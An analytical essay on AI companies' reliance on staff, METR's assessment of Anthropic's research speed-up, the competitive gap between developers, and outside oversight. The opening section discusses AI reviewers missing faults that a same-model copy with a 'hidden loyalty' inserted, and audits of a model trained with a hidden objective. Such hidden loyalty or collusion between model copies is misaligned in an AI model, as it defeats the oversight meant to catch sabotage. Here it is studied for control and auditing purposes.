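It will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless changes, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, which is as many as the twenty employees can check. In this example, AI makes the employees far more effective, but the company still needs them.

The calculation depends on the reviewer being trustworthy. If it is a copy of the model that made the changes, it may have the same blind spots. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it misses all five for the same reason, the chance of catching at least one falls from 99 to 69 per cent. If both copies have the same hidden loyalty, that chance may be close to zero. A company could reduce this risk by using a reviewer from another developer, or an older model that people understand better, and by regularly planting faults to see whether the reviewer reports them.

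Auditors also need enough access. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but could not examine its parameters or training data. Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which usually failed in a single attempt but did better when researchers combined the results of many attempts. Those agents were much weaker than the systems of late 2026, so AI auditors may now do better. On the other hand, the teams knew there was something to find, and no company was trying to hide it from them. A real auditor would also need to know that the records were complete, since no reviewer can find a deleted instruction.

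Someone independent also has to direct the auditors, or influence could become more concentrated even as auditing improves. If the chief executive decides what they look for and who reads their findings, better auditing will let her learn more about her staff without anyone else learning more about her. The same AI that searches for a hidden loyalty could search employees' messages to find out who had spoken to a journalist.

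A board committee, a regulator or an outside auditor could direct the AI instead, provided that the chief executive could not dismiss them or suppress their reports. They would need money for computing power, people who understood the results, and good enough models, which they might not get if the company kept its best ones for internal use. Companies have a strong competitive reason to automate research but much less reason to give outsiders this access, so cheap AI labour will not produce independent scrutiny unless somebody insists on it.

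## How much AI companies still depend on their staff, and how fast AI speeds up research

An AI company has to listen to its staff only while it needs them. The most detailed evidence of how much a frontier developer still needs its staff comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 let researchers from the evaluation group METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR aimed to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed, not how many people have a say in the work.

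### What METR found

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people did the study between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

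Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result somebody can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

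Anthropic's public releases show only some of this, because METR also had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. The newsletter thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, without the latest internal models, was about 1.7. The newer models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

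### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis matter just as much.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's allowance for one unusually large training run | 1.4 times |

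Many of the alternative results depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test tasks, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost all of METR's variations still gave a figure of around two.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, in which case part of its acceleration was a return to the industry's normal pace. Or its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, which would make its recent progress look smaller than it was.

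Ord, a philosopher, objects instead that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off gain in ability. If that gain explains part of the rise in scores, the underlying pace increased by only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

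Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but it does not help readers who have not seen the rest of the evidence. They have good grounds to believe that Anthropic sped up, but they mostly have to trust METR that a factor of 2 is a better estimate than 1.4. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provides some independent support. He tried to check the result with public data, and 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

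The tests' focus on tasks that are easy to grade, such as coding problems, is a more serious limitation for questions about staff. It may take a year to tell whether a decision about which research to pursue was right. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at easily graded tasks while the company still needed its researchers just as much to make those decisions. But the tests may also miss progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

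### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

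The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. But if Anthropic took away the people and kept the AI, progress might almost stop, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. For now, AI speeds up research mainly by helping the people who do it. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early indications that AI might soon make important contributions alone.

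In the interviews, one researcher said that setting up a test of an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now test far more ideas. Another said that people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked. 80,000 Hours adds that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. The timing fits METR's explanation, but it would also fit any other change Anthropic made that autumn.

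METR's finding about computing power is about training. It doesn't address Dean Ball's point that developers have also bought far more computing power to run their AI. METR did have some basis for judging this, because Anthropic gave METR figures on its own spending on agents.

Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

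There were already reasons to distrust such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, citing its own research on how badly people judge these effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a previous claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if each technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

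Even if employees really were 12 times as productive, Anthropic's progress might only double. Suppose that people's work takes up a fraction p of the time needed for a round of research, and that waiting for computers to finish experiments takes up the rest. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast and the computers no faster, the whole round speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

If p is 55 per cent, the result is about 2. People's work would take up about 9 per cent of each round, and the company would spend most of its time waiting for experiments. But it might still need a person to decide what to test before it could start the next round. The share of each round that people's work takes up is therefore a poor guide to whether the company could do without them.

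### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR said Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

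Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

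The safety argument is reasonable for a new training method. It is much weaker for the number of people who approve an experiment, because knowing that number would not help a competitor build a better model. METR also had access to this kind of information. Its list of sources, which thezvi quotes, includes headcount and records that attribute progress to particular employees.

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

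### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published its study, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold and only one involves replacing researchers, so the announcement did not necessarily mean that AI was ready to replace Anthropic's.

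One fairly direct test of whether Anthropic still needs its staff is whether a model could substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said on 9 November that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to passing this test.

The other way to meet the threshold is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic compares this progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it had made without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic said it had met the threshold this way, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from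 them.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's overall judgement, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, was that the public report "understates the level of acceleration".

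The documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public show that the company struggles to track its own progress. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. It announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration will always recognise it late.

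Anthropic also warned investors that parts of its work might become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". If that happened, employees would lose influence without executives necessarily gaining any. To address this risk, Anthropic's policy includes a plan called "eyes on everything", under which the company would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. The records could restrain executives or increase their power, depending on who could search them.

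McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

### What the companies' figures count

AI companies publish several other measures of automation. The figures look comparable but count quite different things.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | More than 80% in May 2026 | Code written by Claude that the company accepted into its codebase |
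| Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Work that Claude mostly completes from a general request, under supervision |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | An AI system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |
| Google's new code | 50%, reported in 2026 | Code generated by AI |

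Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic has risen from a few per cent before February 2025, which is a big change in how programmers spend their day. But that share can rise without people writing less code. If Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is still 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to ship. Engineers may well type far less code than they once did, but these two figures don't establish that.

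The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant here, because it describes how people and AI divide a task. It rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias them, and a steep rise might partly reflect how the models apply the categories. Supervision would also cover both many people checking Claude's work carefully and a few people each approving hundreds of results a day.

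OpenAI's claim is about a system that takes instructions. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, more than half needed a person to step in. This is good evidence that OpenAI still depended on people in September 2026, but it is less clear whether it needed many of them, since one skilled person might be able to help dozens of agents in a day.

### Evidence that people are still needed

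In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He takes forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person, and compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

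Naam and METR measure different things. METR studied how fast one company's models were improving, mainly on tasks with clear answers. Naam looks at how much messy work two other companies can hand over to AI. Anthropic has not published comparable data about real work, so Naam could not test whether it was further ahead. Both could be right, because a model's scores may rise quickly while its users still have to explain unclear tasks, notice mistakes and decide when something is finished.

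*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a small experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are too few for general conclusions, and developers had stronger models by the end of the year. Still, the agents failed to produce answers that experts accepted, a part of research that coding statistics don't measure.

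In theory, too, AI companies could still need people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, includes human labour among the inputs that could run short, but its theory doesn't determine how many people would supply that labour.

METR's results have nevertheless changed some sceptics' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and later said he had been seriously wrong. Evidence that companies still need most of their researchers could therefore go out of date quickly.

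### Who actually makes the decisions

Formal authority over AI models was concentrated before AI did much of the research. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough to continue training or release a model. They then informed the board and a separate trust that helps choose board members. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of safety staff makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

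Automation can reduce the number of people whose advice leaders hear before making such decisions, or whose cooperation they need to carry them out. It can hardly reduce the number who sign them, so the change would not appear on an organisation chart.

A recent decision at Anthropic shows how little outsiders can tell about who influences an AI company's decisions. In November 2026 its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, but could use it for safety work immediately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume and what counts as safety work. This is a fair criticism of the company's accountability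 to outsiders, but it does not show whether two executives chose the delay or hundreds of researchers demanded it.

Using AI to run experiments could give ordinary researchers more influence or less. When an experiment took two days to set up, a junior researcher with an unusual idea might have had to persuade a manager to spare the time. If Claude can set it up in an afternoon, she can try it without asking, so she gains some influence over what the company learns. But a senior researcher who once needed three colleagues to run her experiments can also manage without them, and they lose the chance to tell her that an idea is bad or dangerous.

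Faster progress and more AI-written code aren't enough to tell these cases apart. One researcher called hiring the biggest factor in Anthropic's speed. If that is right, more people might have a say than before. Total headcount isn't enough to tell the cases apart either, since a company might add sales staff while its research team shrank.

Better evidence would start with the number of research staff, counted separately from sales and support, and how it changes over time. It would also include how many people can use an unreleased model, see its safety test results and give instructions to the agents that train its successor. A company could also record how often its staff change or stop a project that its leaders want, and how many AI decisions each supervisor approves in a day. If employees kept the right to object but their objections changed fewer and fewer projects, they would be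 losing influence.

The effective number of firms, a measure of market concentration, could be adapted by using each researcher's share of a company's progress in place of each firm's market share. If 100 researchers contribute equally, the effective number is 100. If ten of them account for half of the progress and the other 90 share the rest equally, it falls to 36, even though the headcount is the same. This would measure contributions, not decisions, but a company finds it hardest to ignore the people whose contributions it cannot replace. Anthropic has already given METR its headcount and its records of who contributed to its progress, so it may be able to calculate such a figure from existing data.

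## Whether the leading developers are pulling away

Competitors can restrain even a company that no longer needs most of its staff, but only if they keep up with it. By December 2026 no developer had pulled away from the others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept overtaking one another, and the best downloadable models were matching the leaders' earlier scores within about three to seven months. But there are signs of a widening gap in the models that companies keep to themselves or sell only to approved customers, and in the money and chips needed to build the next ones.

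### How long a lead lasts

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Each led for less than 100 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Companies stay in front for longer than models do, because a leading model's successor often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. Epoch's scores also put OpenAI first from 11 December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026, with four models in a row. A count of leading models therefore makes the race look more open than it was. But OpenAI was hardly pulling away. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the margin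 of error on each score is several points.

The leading developers were still close in autumn 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November to lead the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard, gave the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI the same score and called the frontier a two-horse race. The two rankings differ on whether Google belongs in the leading group, but neither has one company far ahead.

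### How far behind open-weight models are

If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading companies' models, people outside those companies can soon run similar AI without anyone's permission. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged three months, or about seven points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months and the gap at eight points.

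To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which no leading model had been significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scoring. If it must have the higher score, the lag grows from four months to six. The longer figure fits the eight-point gap better, since the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or eight points in a little over six months.

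Both figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of how well models follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

The gap has narrowed in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested two Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as Claude Opus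 4.6, released four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It declines to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

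The trend is unclear because Epoch's average lag rose by a month while AISI's fell. Epoch compared an average over almost three years with one over five months, and AISI looked at a single skill. However, the two sets of figures for the size of the lag in 2026 are fairly close to each other and to the range of four to eight months that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew from other organisations' data.

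Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also from the end of the year, warns that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind if American restrictions on chips and new defences against imitation take effect. This forecast doesn't contradict Raschka's figures, which measure models that already exist.

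### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months and a gap in ability can move in different directions. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a competitor four months behind is 5 points short of the leader. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the competitor stays four months behind, it is 10 points short.

| Frontier progress per year | Gap with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 5 points |
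|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5 points | 4 months |
| 30 points | 10 points | 2 months |
| 60 points | 20 points | 1 month |

When software progress accelerates, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability, as with the two rivals three months apart in the earlier example. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR found in Anthropic's scores, a competitor four months and 5 points behind would have to cut its lag to about two months to keep the gap at 5 points.

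Data from June 2026 show how different the lag in months and the gap in points can be. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis ranking to date each open-weight model against the first closed model with the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60, 9 points higher. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2026 the leader scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. The gap had apparently doubled to 18 points, even though Raschka's figure for Kimi was only about three months.

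This is what one would expect if the leaders had sped up, but it does not clearly show that they did. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, and the new ones put Chinese models slightly further behind. A point on its scale also does not correspond to a fixed difference in ability. An 18-point gap might mean that one model can do a valuable job and the other cannot, or that both can do it and differ only on harder problems.

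For many customers a weaker model is already good enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's earlier R1 model for economically valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025. The value of a lead therefore depends on the task. A leading developer may earn little extra from summarising documents slightly better, but a small advantage in AI research or in finding software flaws could be worth a great deal.

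### How competitors keep up

Reaching a level of ability takes much less computing power once another developer has already reached it. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. DeepSeek appears to have trained V4-Pro with about a seventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

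Using such a model is also cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the price of completing hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These are advertised prices, which companies can set below cost to win customers. Still, if a developer stopped improving, others would soon sell the same ability for much less.

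Some of the saving comes from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Many people think Chinese companies have relied on it heavily, although several deny this. Distillation has become harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to imitators. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with these obstacles.

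Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users, and the company set up a new laboratory with researchers it had hired from its competitors. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI had reached about four months earlier. The new researchers helped Meta return to near the frontier within a year, although its enormous amounts of money and computing power also contributed.

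Leaks can spread a model even faster. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the parameters of its first Llama model, and within about a week anyone could download them from the internet.

Automation would change how much a competitor gains from each of these routes. If AI systems do most of the research, the people a competitor hires will know less about how the models work, so hiring them will help less. Stealing the parameters of the AI system that does the research would help much more, since the competitor would get a copy of the whole workforce, though it would still need enough chips to run the system.

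### Models that the public cannot use

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch points out that the leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for reasons of safety, competition or cost, so the real gap between closed and open-weight models may be larger than the one it measured. METR's study, for example, included three unreleased Anthropic models.

Comparisons of public models can hide a widening gap between the leading developers if some wait longer than others to release their models. Suppose one developer uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, while its competitor releases models at once. If their public models are equally capable, the first developer is four months ahead. If both wait four months, the public ranking is out of date but puts them in the right order. Automation gives developers a stronger reason to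 wait, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more to them as an internal tool than as a product, though they still lose revenue by waiting.

Some released models are also available only to a few customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security organisations. In tests, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its checks. TecAdmin explains that it is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The public therefore gets most of what the model can do, and a company that fails Anthropic's checks is at a disadvantage only in those two fields.

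These restrictions have good safety reasons, since a model that finds software flaws for people to repair can also find them for criminals. They also give the developer influence it would not have if a dozen others sold the same thing, because it decides which banks and governments can be first to look for weaknesses in their software. That influence lasts until somebody offers an equally good model without these restrictions, which has recently taken four to seven months, according to AISI's figures.

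### Chips and money

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each stage of AI's supply chain is, from minerals to finished models. The index is 10,000 divided by the effective number of firms. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

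| Stage | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

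Markets become much more concentrated closer to the physical inputs, and Akimitsu concludes that the public debate's focus on model developers is misplaced. But the figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models from many suppliers, and those programmers are probably more willing to shop around than a bank with a long contract. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is only a stand-in for the whole market. It also measures which models people use, not which are best.

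Counting countries instead of companies gives a very different result. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by their developers' country, the effective number of countries falls from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Almost all of these models now come from the United States and China.

ASML's monopoly doesn't by itself help one AI developer pull ahead of another, because its machines make chips for all of them. The monopoly matters when a government or a supplier decides who gets the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States recently tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result, while data centres in the region have spare capacity. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If Huawei's chips are good enough, the restrictions will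 have delayed Chinese developers while giving them their own supply of chips.

China has leverage of its own. It required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but without gallium a factory can't make the chips that need it. Ending this dependence would take years, but Akimitsu argues that other countries could do it, because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore and Western refineries already process about a third of the world's supply without recovering it.

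The market for models might end up with few firms even if everybody could buy chips. Akimitsu credits Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) with the most rigorous explanation, which is that computing power, data and talent all bring economies of scale and scope. Economies of scale arise because a model costs the same to train however many people use it. If two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, one with 500 million customers needs to recover $20 from each, while one with 50 million needs to recover $200. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions, so a company that sells all three services spreads the cost further.

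These advantages can reinforce themselves. Marciniak's (2026) research review, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cycle in which more computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Cheap models from DeepSeek and Zhipu weaken this cycle by taking customers who would otherwise pay for the leader's older models. The cycle is strongest when customers will pay much more for the best model than for last year's.

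Competing with the leading developers already takes more money than almost anyone can raise. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, yet demand for AI computing appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, companies that reserved capacity years ahead have an advantage over newcomers. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. These are commitments to future spending, and they could become a burden if revenue disappoints. But a start-up competing on the same scale would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from investors before it had a comparable product.

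### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be scores for the best internal models of several developers, with the date each model finished training. If the top company's lead in these scores over the second and third companies grew for a year or more, it would be pulling away, whatever the public rankings showed. Anthropic's data alone can't establish this, because its competitors may have sped up just as much.

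Developers would need a common test to compare their models. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves and asked other developers to adopt a shared measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki proposed the measure to help companies pace their progress safely, but people could also use the numbers to see who was ahead and by how much. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to use the same text, and none of their models could have seen it in training.

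Each developer's share of computing power would show whether competitors could still catch up with the leader. A useful count would separate research chips from those that serve customers, because only research chips speed up a company's next model. If one company's share of research computing rose from 25 to 50 per cent, its competitors would have reason to worry even if their models were still as good.

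Outsiders can more easily observe developers joining or leaving the frontier. Meta's recovery shows that a rich company could still get back to near the frontier in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI fell behind for a time. On Epoch's index, its Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but Grok 4.3 Beta was nine points behind the leader in April 2026. It would be more serious than one slow release if several developers stopped training frontier models because they could not afford the next one, and no company without a trillion-dollar parent took their place.

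## Whether outsiders can see and check what AI companies do

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it and compare it with its competitors. Outsiders know much less about the models a company keeps for its own use, how much research those models do and who gives them instructions. Outsiders can check this work only if they find out about it in time and have some way to act on what they learn.

Little public information exists on how AI companies are automating their research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, calls an October 2026 report a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting by developers or leading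 hardware vendors on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's own ideas.

The RAND paper adds that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. If an undisclosed system did, outsiders might not know.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Many rules on AI apply only when a company releases a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that such rules miss the risks of automated research, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. It points out that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models.

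The table shows what three of the main laws require.

| Law | Who learns what | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's emergency office gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
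| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator gets incident reports | 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| The EU's AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission gets incident reports and can demand documents | Without undue delay | Examine the model, order it off the EU market, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover |

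Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must, normally every three months, send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

But the company makes the assessment itself, and the public has no right to see the summary. SB 53 also does not require developers to report how many people understand the research or have a say in it. A developer could cut that number from a thousand to twenty without having to report it, as long as it did not think the cut made a catastrophe more likely.

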